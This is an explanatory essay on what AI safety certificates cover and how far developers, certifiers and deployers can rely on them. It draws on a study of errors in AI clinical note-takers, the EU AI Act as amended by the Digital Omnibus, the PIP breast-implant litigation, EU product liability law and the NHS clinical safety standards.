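# What developers and deployers must verify before relying on AI safety certifications

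## What an AI safety certificate says and who relies on it

An AI safety certificate is a formal statement that an artificial intelligence system, or the company that builds it, meets a stated requirement. The requirement might concern how often the system makes mistakes, whether it treats groups of people alike, or how the company manages risk. Buyers want certificates because they can seldom inspect the system themselves. A hospital, for example, does not see the data a supplier used to train its model or the tests the model failed during development. The wider practice, called conformity assessment, is much older than AI. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of two international standards bodies, defines it as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled".

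A certificate involves three parties. The *developer* builds the system and vouches for it; laws also call it the provider, manufacturer or supplier. The *certifier* is an outside body that examines the system or the company and signs a statement about it. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital or a bank. ISO/IEC classify checks along the same lines. First-party checks are done by the supplier, second-party checks by people with an interest in using what is supplied, and third-party checks by someone independent of both. Their vocabulary has a word for a statement signed by the supplier (a declaration) and one for a statement signed by an outsider (a certification), but none for a statement by the user. Presumably users check for their own benefit and sign nothing, so their share of the work is easy to overlook.

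A small medical clinic has good reason to want some assurance before it buys an AI note-taker, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the entry for the patient's record, which the doctor then reads and signs. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) put the same 142 mock consultations through three commercial note-takers and found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations after telephone calls, where no examination was possible. The rate drops to 24.8% without the invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented. The study had no doctor-written notes for comparison, so its figures do not show that the software does worse than a doctor. Its authors sell evaluation tools, but an independent clinician reviewed twelve of the errors and upheld all twelve.

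### Four kinds of certificate

The supplier's salesperson will probably have a document to show the clinic. How much the clinic can rely on it depends a good deal on what kind of document it is.

An AI safety certificate may be a self-declaration, which the developer signs about its own product. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, for example, lists note-taker suppliers who have certified themselves against set criteria. It tells English health bodies: "All assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation". A developer knows its product best, but has an incentive to interpret the evidence favourably. Hiring a consultant who acts for the developer and under its control does not remove that incentive, and ISO/IEC still count the work as first-party.

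An outside body issues a product certificate to assert that the one product it examined met a published requirement. The certificate does not cover other versions of the product or hazards not included in the requirement. In Europe, some products need a certificate from a notified body, a certifier that a member state has authorised, before they can carry the CE mark.

Some certificates cover the company rather than its product. The best-known basis for one is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. According to *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), it requires a firm to define responsibilities for oversight, assess the AI's impact, manage risk over the AI's whole life, and have written policies. Software buyers also encounter SOC 2, which leads to an auditor's attestation rather than a certificate in the strict sense. These practices are worth having, but a company could follow all of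 them and still sell a note-taker that invents allergies, because the certifier examined how the company is managed and didn't check the notes.

Unlike a certificate, an evaluation report gives plenty of detail about the testing but often no verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, distinguishes evaluation, which measures or describes a system, from verification, which confirms whether a claim is true. An error rate of 31.3%, for example, is an evaluation result. It becomes a certificate only when somebody sets a limit, compares the figure with it and signs the result.

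A reported error rate also depends heavily on who counted the errors and how. When Fox and colleagues kept the AI reviewer and the evidence fixed but replaced a strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors that the reviewer upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Fox and colleagues also mention a supplier that published a 90.2% score for capturing information but counted only major or critical gaps as defects. A clinic that asks a supplier for its error rate learns very little unless it also asks how the supplier calculated it.

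### A claim with conditions attached

All four kinds rest on a claim of the same form: *this version, used in this way and under these conditions, has this property.* For the note-taker, the claim might be that version 4.1 leaves a serious error in fewer than one signed note in a hundred when it summarises face-to-face consultations in English and a doctor reads every draft. The certificate's *scope* is the version, the use, the risks and the period it covers. Its *conditions of use* are the circumstances under which the claim is meant to hold.

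The clinic only wants to know whether its own notes will be safe enough. To judge that from the certificate, it needs three more facts, so a deployer has three questions to ask.

1. Is the certificate genuine? Someone competent must really have examined the evidence and signed.
2. Does it cover this version and this use?
3. Do its conditions hold here?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the software may still be safe, but the certificate no longer gives the clinic a reason to think so.

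A logo alone doesn't show that a certificate is genuine, so the clinic can ask the certifier whether it issued the certificate and whether the certificate is still valid, since an issuer can suspend or withdraw one. The clinic can also check for *accreditation*, a recognised authority's finding that the certifier is competent and impartial. Even when a certificate is genuine, the assurance it provides is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, as ISO/IEC point out.

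It is harder to define what a certificate covers for software than for a boiler. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier from any of the three products, which their makers update continuously, so they could only date their results. Without a version identifier, a clinic cannot confirm that the product it is using is the one that was certified. A product's use can also change. A note-taker that begins to suggest diagnoses is doing a different job from one that summarises, so NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* tells health organisations to pay close attention to a product's capabilities and ensure it has the right device certification where it needs one.

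Conditions can lapse even when the software does not change. Fox and colleagues report that in Great Britain, an AI note-taker that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device, on the condition that a clinician reviews the summary. But they cite a supplier's study in which clinicians working unaided noticed errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4%. Some of that gap may be due to the automated reviewer being too strict. Participants at a regulator's workshop also described clinicians checking less as a product proves reliable. If they are right, a product's reliability weakens the review that its exemption depends on.

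ISO/IEC distinguish *verification*, which confirms that a claim about what has already happened is true, from *validation*, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The developer's test results can be verified, but the claim that the notes will be good in this clinic next winter can at most be shown to be plausible.

### Who can check what

Most disputes about who should check something are about who can see the evidence, who controls the condition in question, and who can do the check at the lowest cost. For example, it would be unreasonable to ask a five-doctor clinic to inspect a model's training data, or to ask the developer to check whether the clinic's doctors read their drafts.

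The developer holds most of the evidence, and even specialists see little of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside assessments of the leading AI companies rely on public information and public products. Its central argument is that meaningful assurance needs access to confidential material. A clinic will not get that access, but it can reasonably ask whether someone else did.

The deployer often controls how a system is used. The clinic decides which consultations the software is used in, whether the record system gives it the patient's name and allergies, and how many minutes a doctor has for each draft. The developer can write "a clinician must review every note" in the manual but cannot enforce this. For this reason *Frontier AI Auditing*, which deals only with developers, still calls for separate assessments in the settings where people use the systems.

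A developer has a cost advantage because it can test once for all its customers. But *local validation*, in which a deployer tests a product with its own data, people and workflow, can be cheaper than one might expect. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI calls to check their 565 notes. That excludes the slow work of playing consultations to the products in real time and, with real patients, getting data-protection approvals. The test also needs a large enough sample. When they used only a fifth of the notes, the range of uncertainty ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, which is narrow enough to identify a very bad product but too wide to choose between two whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

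Certifiers are most useful when the deployer lacks the skill to assess a system and the developer is too close to it to judge impartially. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, makes that case for independent firms, but concedes that they are a fairly small part of a British assurance market of 524 companies. Langenbucher borrows the idea of an "expectations gap" from financial auditing, where the public may believe that auditors will find any error, although neither their contract nor their powers of investigation justify that belief. Fear for their reputation disciplines certifiers only if customers can observe their failures, and the newer AI specialists have less to lose because they have not had time to build much of a reputation.

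### How much checking is enough

A well-known test in American negligence law for whether somebody should have taken a precaution comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew in New York harbour adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges, which broke loose shortly afterwards. One barge, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, sprang a leak and sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant, who could have called for help in time, had been ashore since the previous afternoon. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) held that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). Skipping the precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

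The formula needs adjusting for an imperfect check, because a test that finds only some faults removes only part of the expected loss. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) therefore compares the cost with the *change* in probability multiplied by the loss. Suppose the clinic could run a local test for $20,000, and that without it there is a 2% chance of a $2 million loss, perhaps from a missed allergy. The expected loss is 0.02 × $2,000,000 = $40,000. If the test catches a share q of the faults, it is worth running when $20,000 < q × $40,000.

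| Share of faults caught | Expected loss prevented | Cost of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $40,000 | $20,000 | Worth running |
| Half | $20,000 | $20,000 | Break-even |
| A tenth | $4,000 | $20,000 | Not worth running |

The calculation assumes that all faults are equally dangerous and that the clinic acts on what it finds. Hand's original formula would have justified all three tests, since $20,000 is less than $40,000 regardless of what each test can detect.

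Suppose a sound certificate for the right version means the developer's own work has already cut the chance of loss to 0.5%. The remaining expected loss is $10,000, so even a perfect local test would not be worth its $20,000 price. If the certificate is worthless, the expected loss is still $40,000 and the clinic should test. A clinic that is 80% sure of the certificate faces an average loss of $16,000 (0.8 × $10,000 plus 0.2 × $40,000), so it would skip the test. But if it could first find out whether the certificate was sound, it would accept the $10,000 expected loss 80% of the time and buy a perfect test the other 20%, at an average cost of $12,000. Finding out is therefore worth up to $4,000, far more than it costs to email the certifier and spend an hour comparing version numbers.

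*The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls the ethics behind adding up everyone's costs and losses in this way controversial. It proposes comparing people in pairs, starting with whoever bears the heaviest burden and whoever faces the greatest expected loss. For the clinic, that would mean weighing the cost to its owners against the danger to its most exposed patient, such as someone with a severe penicillin allergy, rather than against the total across all its patients.

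### When the duty is divided

Whether the clinic is at fault can depend on whether it may assume that the developer did its part. In an example from Feldman and Kim, an accident has a one-in-ten chance of costing $1,000. The injurer could rule it out for $60, and the victim could halve the chance for $40. It is cheapest for the injurer to act. If neither does, a court that judges the victim against what the injurer *should* have done will find the victim blameless, because the $40 would have prevented nothing if the injurer had acted. A court that judges the victim against what the injurer *actually* did will find the victim careless too, because the victim could have spent $40 to prevent $50 of expected loss.

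They argue that Hand took the second view, and his words support this. He wrote that in a crowded wartime harbour it was "not beyond reasonable expectation" that others might work without adequate care. The barge's owner bore a third of the damages from the sinking. The first view is more lenient towards deployers and makes sense when they cannot tell whether the developer did its work, but it is hard to defend for a clinic that could have found out by sending an email.

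One danger of dividing the duty to verify is that each side counts on the other to do it. A certificate makes this easier because it can gain trust as it passes between firms, even if no one adds evidence. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* gives an example. The British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, issued a certificate for a cladding panel in January 2008. In April 2014 the manufacturer, Arconic, gave a copy to the subcontractor Harley to support the panel's use on the London tower block, and Harley passed it on to the main contractor and the architect. None of these handovers added a test. The certificate applied to panels already cut and shaped for fixing, the only form in which anyone had tested them for fire, and the inquiry knows of no certificate for the panels as they left Arconic's factory. A fire in the tower killed 72 people in 2017, and the inquiry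 concluded that the building's external walls had not adequately resisted the spread of the flames.

The other danger is less serious but probably more common, and it is that every deployer pays for the same check. If two hundred clinics each spend $20,000 looking for the same design fault in the same note-taker, they spend $4 million on a check the developer could have done once and published. That money would be more useful for checking what differs between clinics, such as patients' accents or the number of telephone consultations.

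## The EU AI Act: the developer declares, the distributor checks the mark, the deployer follows the instructions

The European Union's AI Act treats risky AI systems much as older European laws treat lifts, toys and medical devices. Before selling such a system, the developer must check it against a list of legal requirements, sign a declaration that it meets them and attach the CE mark. The mark is therefore a certificate, and for most high-risk uses of AI only the developer vouches for it. Importers and distributors then check the paperwork, and the organisation that uses the system follows the developer's instructions.

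*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the 2024 Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the whole Act with the changes marked. The duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A buyer in late 2026 should therefore not expect to find the Act's mark on a hiring tool.

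### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product that contains it or the task it performs. The Act covers AI that acts as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices, where European product law already requires an outside assessment. Annex III lists the high-risk tasks under eight headings. These tasks include ranking job applicants, scoring credit, marking exams, pricing life insurance, sorting emergency calls and examining asylum claims.

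A developer can decide that its system does not belong on the list if the system poses no significant risk and, for example, only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The developer must write down its reasons and register the system, but it doesn't need anyone's approval beforehand. Software that copies CVs into a standard template could plausibly qualify, but software that ranks applicants by their personal data almost certainly could not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. So when a salesperson says a product isn't high-risk, that is the developer's own judgment. The developer has to show its reasons only to the authorities, but a customer can still ask for them.

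### What the developer checks before it signs

A company that wants to sell a CV-ranking tool in the EU first needs a risk management process (Article 9) that continues for as long as the tool is in use. The company works out how the tool could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, perhaps by marking down applicants with career breaks. It estimates those risks under normal use and under misuse it can reasonably foresee. Then it redesigns the tool, adds safeguards or warns customers until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the tool before sale against measures and thresholds it set in advance.

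Setting the threshold before testing stops a developer from choosing one that its product has already met. But the Act sets no maximum error rate for ranking CVs. The developer picks the threshold, which only has to be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so two tools with the same mark could differ considerably in quality. European technical standards should eventually narrow that choice, and their delay is one of the main reasons for the new dates.

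The data used to train and test the tool must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places the tool is intended for (Article 10). The tool must be able to record events automatically (Article 12), let a person override or stop it (Article 14), and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security (Article 15). The company also needs a quality management system (Article 17), meaning written procedures for activities such as design changes, testing and incident reporting.

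The developer prepares two sets of documents, and the customer normally receives only one. The technical documentation (Article 11) describes the version, the design choices and the training data, and includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Authorities and notified bodies can examine it, but the Act gives an ordinary deployer no right to see it. The deployer receives the instructions for use (Article 13), which must state the tool's purpose, its expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, how the tool performs for particular groups. They must also describe the human oversight the tool needs. An employer can therefore work out most of the certificate's scope and conditions of use from the instructions, but cannot check the evidence behind them.

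Next, the conformity assessment (Article 43) checks all of this against the Act's requirements. The developer then signs the EU declaration of conformity (Article 47), taking responsibility for compliance. It attaches the CE mark (Article 48), in digital form if it supplies the system digitally, and keeps the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years.

### When the developer may sign alone

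For seven of the eight headings in Annex III, including employment, education and credit, the developer assesses its own compliance without a notified body. In this procedure, called internal control, the developer confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation.

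Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the exception. A developer that has fully applied the official European standards can choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards do not exist yet, or the developer has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body unless it can rely on substitute specifications from the European Commission.

For AI in regulated products, the law on that product determines whether an outside body must assess the AI. If a medical device already needs a notified body, that body checks the AI requirements in the same assessment. The Digital Omnibus makes clear that adding AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to hire a certifier. If the product's law allows self-assessment against official standards, the manufacturer can still self-assess, provided it has also applied standards or specifications that cover all the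 AI requirements. The Omnibus also removed machinery from this arrangement. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

A buyer can tell from the CE mark which assessment route the developer took. If a notified body was responsible, its identification number must follow the letters. A hiring tool will normally carry only the letters, which do not indicate outside approval.

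If there is a number, the buyer can look it up in the Commission's public list, which shows what each body may assess. The European Parliament and Council explain that new codes will tie each authorisation to particular types of AI, so a body that is competent to assess AI in lifts is not automatically competent to assess face recognition. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for a system on the Annex III list and five years for AI in a product.

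Whether self-declaration is good enough for hiring and credit is debatable. In its favour, the developer has the evidence, and there may not be enough certifiers to examine every tool. The Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other seven headings, but the Commission must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. But faults in a hiring tool are hard to notice from outside, because an applicant ranked 400th seldom learns that a better tool would have ranked her twelfth. Complaints are therefore a poor substitute for an examination before sale, and a careless declaration could go unchallenged for years.

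### Who has to look at the mark

An importer brings into the EU a system that carries the name of a developer based elsewhere, and a distributor resells a system already on the European market. Both must make certain checks before they pass the system on.

| Check | Importer (Art. 23) | Distributor (Art. 24) | Deployer (Art. 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer carried out the conformity assessment | Yes | No | No |
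| Technical documentation exists | Yes | No | No |
| CE mark is present | Yes | Yes | No |
| Declaration and instructions are present | Yes | Yes | No, but must follow the instructions |
| Developer has appointed an EU representative | Yes | No | No |
| Developer has given its contact details and has a quality management system | No | Yes | No |
| System is in the EU database | No | No | Public bodies only |

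These are mostly checks that documents exist. Importers and distributors do not have to test a system, but they must hold it back if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. For importers, that includes having reason to suspect that its documents are fake.

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current text of Article 26. None of the article's twelve paragraphs requires a private deployer to look for the CE mark, read the declaration or confirm that an assessment took place. The omission looks deliberate, since a few articles earlier the Act explicitly gives these duties to importers and distributors.

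A lawyer could argue that the text implies a duty to check. A deployer must have the instructions in order to follow them. It must also suspend a system if it has reason to believe the system endangers people, and a missing mark might add to its suspicions. But an unmarked system can be safe, so the second argument is weak on its own.

A private deployer that never checks for the mark can still be liable under other laws, because Article 26 leaves its duties under those laws intact. Checking takes a few minutes, so a court applying Judge Hand's test, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected loss without it, would easily conclude that a careful employer would have checked.

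The missing duty matters more for software than for lifts. A developer in Dublin can sell a subscription to an employer in Lyon without an importer or distributor, and then no business except the developer has to check the mark before the employer starts ranking people. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to verify that the declaration and documentation exist and that the assessment took place. The representative works for the developer, but it must resign and tell the authorities if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act.

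Before using a system on the Annex III list, a public authority must find it in the EU's database and register its own use, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page confirms. If the system is missing, the authority must not use it and must tell the developer or distributor. Police, migration and border systems go into a non-public section, and countries register critical infrastructure systems nationally.

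Developers enter their own systems in the database, so an entry shows only that the developer has publicly claimed to comply. Checking for one is still useful because it is quick and catches companies that are unaware of the AI Act. Private deployers also have good reason to search the public part of the database.

### What the deployer must do itself

The deployer's duties concern what happens after the purchase. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains this largely by the deployer's control over how people use the system. For the employer in Lyon, Article 26 means the following.

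- It must use the tool as the instructions prescribe.
- It must give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A recruiter who has ten seconds per applicant and no power to change the ranking would not meet that description.
- As far as it controls what goes into the tool, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. If the developer designed the tool for English CVs and office jobs, scanned Polish CVs for warehouse jobs are probably outside that purpose.
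- It must monitor how the tool works and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
- It must tell applicants that it uses the tool on them. If it also uses AI to manage its existing staff, it must first tell them and their representatives.

If the employer has reason to think the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used properly, the employer must stop using it and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, the employer must tell the developer immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include injuries and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawfully screening out women would count.

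Article 26 does not require the employer to test the tool on its own past job applications. The employer must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the depth of the monitoring depends on what the developer wrote. For example, employers must compare the shortlisting rates of men and women every quarter if the instructions require it, but vague instructions leave it unclear what they must check. Developers have an incentive to keep the instructions vague, because precise ones make a product look like more work than a competitor's.

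Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it (Article 27). This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer is exempt. The assessment describes the process in which the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, the human oversight, and what the organisation will do if things go wrong. The organisation sends the results to the authorities and updates the assessment when circumstances change.

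In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer. This saves work, but a developer in another country knows little about a town's benefit claimants or its complaints office, which the assessment is meant to cover. Article 27 also sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so a council could describe serious risks, submit the form and continue using the system, as long as it followed its other duties. The Omnibus reduces paperwork by letting deployers refer to their data protection assessments for anything those already cover.

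### When the deployer becomes the developer

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose that the developer assessed.

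The employer in Lyon tells its CV-ranking tool to give more weight to a driving licence, using a setting described in the manual. The developer planned for that, so the employer is still a deployer. The employer then has a contractor retrain the tool on ten years of the employer's own hiring decisions. If the developer didn't plan for customers to retrain it, the original test results no longer describe the tool, and the new version may have learned the preferences of past managers. In that case, the employer has probably become the developer of the modified system, which needs a new conformity assessment even if only the employer uses it.

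A year later the employer cancels the subscription and builds a replacement. It connects a general AI assistant to the inbox for applications and adds the job descriptions and some standing instructions. Every morning the assistant returns a ranked list of applicants. Nobody had classified the assistant as high-risk, but ranking applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the employer has changed the assistant's purpose and is now the developer of a high-risk system. Teichmann reaches the same conclusion about a software firm that integrates a general model into a screening system for HR departments.

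The employer now needs its own risk management, representative test data, test thresholds, technical documentation and quality management system. It must also register the agent, attach a CE mark and sign a declaration of conformity, even though it is the product's only customer. It still has its duties as a deployer. The replacement may have taken an afternoon to build and cost less than the old subscription, but the compliance work could take months.

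It will also need information that only the assistant's developer has. Under the Omnibus, the original developer must in such cases provide sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing, and can now be fined for failing to cooperate. These obligations don't apply if the original developer clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 separately requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and components, but does not specify how this requirement fits with such a ban in a supplier's terms of service.

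The employer should therefore read the terms before building anything. If the terms prohibit use in hiring, the employer would have all of a developer's duties but little of the evidence a developer has, and it probably could not honestly sign the declaration.

The rule is less clear when a single recruiter pastes thirty CVs into the same assistant and asks for the best five. Article 25 depends on the purpose, not on how much anyone has built, so even this could count, though an authority might see it as one employee's misuse of an ordinary product. An employer that doesn't want to be the test case can forbid the practice.

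### What the courts expected of a certifier

Even when a notified body signs, its checks may have been limited. The best-known European example is the scandal over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), PIP had appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, but never inspected its business records or had the implants inspected. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet the quality standards.

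Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that its inspectors could have discovered the fraud by reading delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court thought certification served only to get products onto the market, not to protect patients.

The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed about the purpose but gave her only part of what she wanted. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), it held that notified bodies are involved to protect the end users of medical devices. Under the rules of the time, they had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.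 Whether a patient could claim damages from a careless notified body was a question for national law.

The court based this "duty to be alert" on the certifier's power to suspend or withdraw a certificate, which would mean little if the certifier could ignore signs of trouble. The duty is a sensible minimum, but a certifier that checks little, for example by never opening the accounts, is unlikely to find anything suspicious. EU lawmakers closed part of this gap later in 2017, when a new regulation on medical devices made unannounced audits compulsory.

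National courts ruled differently on TÜV's liability. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because she had not shown that TÜV overlooked any warning signs. But in February 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, it held that the German certification rules do protect patients, so a notified body that breaks them can owe damages. In France, the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

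Distributors of the implants were among those who sued in Toulon, and their position is closer than Schmitt's to that of a business that deploys AI. They had relied on the certificate when they bought and resold the implants, and their losses were financial. The Toulon court accepted their claims, which French law allows under a general rule that anyone who causes loss through fault must pay for it. In Germany, such a claim depends on whether the rule the certifier broke was meant to protect the claimant, so a ruling that certification protects end users is little help to a trader. An employer or hospital that wants to recover its own losses from a certifier would be wise to get a contractual promise before relying on the certificate.

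### How far this carries over to AI

Much of the court's reasoning fits the AI Act. A notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw its certificate if an AI system no longer meets the requirements and the developer does not fix the problem in time. This is close to the rule behind the duty to be alert. The body must also be independent of the developer, must not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgment, and normally needs liability insurance. The Act's stated purpose includes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, so a court could easily conclude that an AI certifier also works for the benefit of the people the system affects. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* also treats the ruling as relevant to private certification in EU law generally.

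In some respects the AI Act goes further than the old device rules. Annex VII gives notified bodies full access to the training and test data where their work requires it. If they are not satisfied with the developer's tests, they must carry out adequate tests themselves. But the Act does not require unannounced visits.

With AI, the warning sign is also more likely to be a series of customer complaints than a purchase record, which might have been the clue with implants. These complaints may reach the certifier only through the developer, which must inform the certifier once it becomes aware that the system presents a risk. Deployers have no duty to write to the certifier, but they can easily send it a copy of their report so that it cannot later say it had no warning.

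The biggest limit is that most high-risk uses on the Annex III list involve no notified body. If a CV-ranking tool discriminates, a rejected applicant has no certifier, such as TÜV, to sue and can turn only to the employer or the developer.

### Does the mark protect the developer in court?

A separate law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, sets out when people can claim compensation for harm from a defective product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

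A developer could hold a valid declaration of conformity and still have to pay damages for a defective product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court considers other factors besides the safety rules. Compliance with the law is a defence only in the rare case where it made the defect unavoidable.

Breaking the rules, by contrast, helps the claimant a great deal, because the court presumes that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The court also presumes a defect if the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence after being ordered to. The developer can try to rebut either presumption, and good test records and logs would help.

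Suppose a clinic in Germany uses an AI note-taker that drops a penicillin allergy from the record, and a patient suffers €300,000 in harm. The patient can claim the full amount from the developer. If a component such as the underlying model caused the defect, its maker can be liable as well. The patient can then claim the full amount from either company, and the two divide it between themselves afterwards. The developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the doctor should have read the draft, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the clinic under national law. The clinic's liability to the patient depends on national rules about fault.

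But the clinic becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the software outside the developer's control and puts the new version to use, unless it proves that the defect lies in a part its changes did not affect. For software that the AI Act covers, the Act's definition of a substantial modification should also decide what counts as substantial here, once that definition applies. The employer that retrained its CV tool would then become the developer under both laws. The original developer is still responsible for its own updates, and for safety updates it should have issued but did not.

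The directive does not help most rejected job applicants. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not discrimination or purely financial losses, so applicants have to rely on equality and data protection law. Businesses cannot claim under it either. It does not make certifiers liable, so patients like Schmitt still have to rely on national law.

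### Why the duties are late

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in products. The Omnibus delayed them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The European Parliament and Council say this was mainly because the standards and guidance developers needed to comply were late, and many countries had not set up their authorities and assessment arrangements in time. They argue that keeping the original dates would have raised compliance costs without justification.

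This argument has some merit. A developer that must choose its own threshold without a standard or an authority to consult may spend a lot of money and still get it wrong. The new dates also give certifiers time to prepare. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can assess the AI in them for now, but must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin.

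Critics answer that the people these systems rank and score did not cause the delay but will be harmed by it. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, called the Commission's wider package of digital changes a major rollback of protections when it appeared in November 2025. The stated reasons for the delay also concern preparation, rather than evidence that hiring or credit tools are less risky than lawmakers thought in 2024. Lawmakers could have brought forward the duties that need no technical standard, such as telling applicants that a machine has ranked them.

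The exemption for older systems is a less visible problem. If a private company's high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers, so an employer that uses an exempt tool will not have to follow Article 26 either. The AI Act would not stop it from ranking applicants without a trained overseer or without telling applicants that it uses the tool. Systems for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

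This gives developers a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning their products, even where a redesign would make them safer. How long the exemption lasts in practice will depend on what counts as a significant change. The Omnibus refers to "individual units" of the same "type and model", terms that suit physical products such as lifts but are hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. An employer that wants to know which rules apply to its CV-ranking tool will have to ask when the developer first sold it and what has changed since, and should get the answer in writing.

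## AI note-taking in the NHS: one safety case from the supplier and another from the hospital

The EU's AI Act leaves most deployers to follow the developer's instructions, but the National Health Service (NHS) in England expects more of its hospitals. Before a hospital uses an AI note-taker, the developer must explain why the product is acceptably safe, and the hospital must then explain why it will be acceptably safe in its own clinics. Each argument, with its supporting evidence, is called a *safety case*.

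### Two standards

DCB0129 is the standard for the developer, which the NHS usually calls the supplier or manufacturer, and DCB0160 is the standard for the organisation that deploys the product. Both cover ordinary health software as well as AI, whether or not the product is a medical device. On each side, a clinical safety officer (a clinician with some training in digital safety) carries out the assessment and signs for it. Top management is still accountable for what the organisation deploys.

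The officer keeps a *hazard log*, a list of the ways the product could harm a patient. For each hazard, the officer records the cause, the likelihood and severity of the harm, the measures that reduce the risk, and the risk that remains. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires developers to trace every hazard from detection to monitoring, in enough detail for a hospital to make its own informed assessment. A *clinical safety case report* then summarises the evidence and contains the argument that the product is safe enough.

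Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that a developer can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for all its customers, but every hospital needs its own DCB0160 assessment, even if a neighbouring hospital has already assessed the same product. The developer doesn't control how each hospital uses the note-taker, and it leaves part of the safety work to the hospital. The AI and Digital Regulations Service advises health and care organisations to look for these "transferred" measures in the developer's report and implement them. If the report lists staff training, for example, the hospital has to train its staff as well as copy the measure into its own assessment.

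Some developers make the hospital's safety case easier to write. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, for software that records patients' consent, lists the measures the hospital has to take. This is a useful checklist, but the hospital still has to carry out the measures and look for hazards the developer didn't think of.

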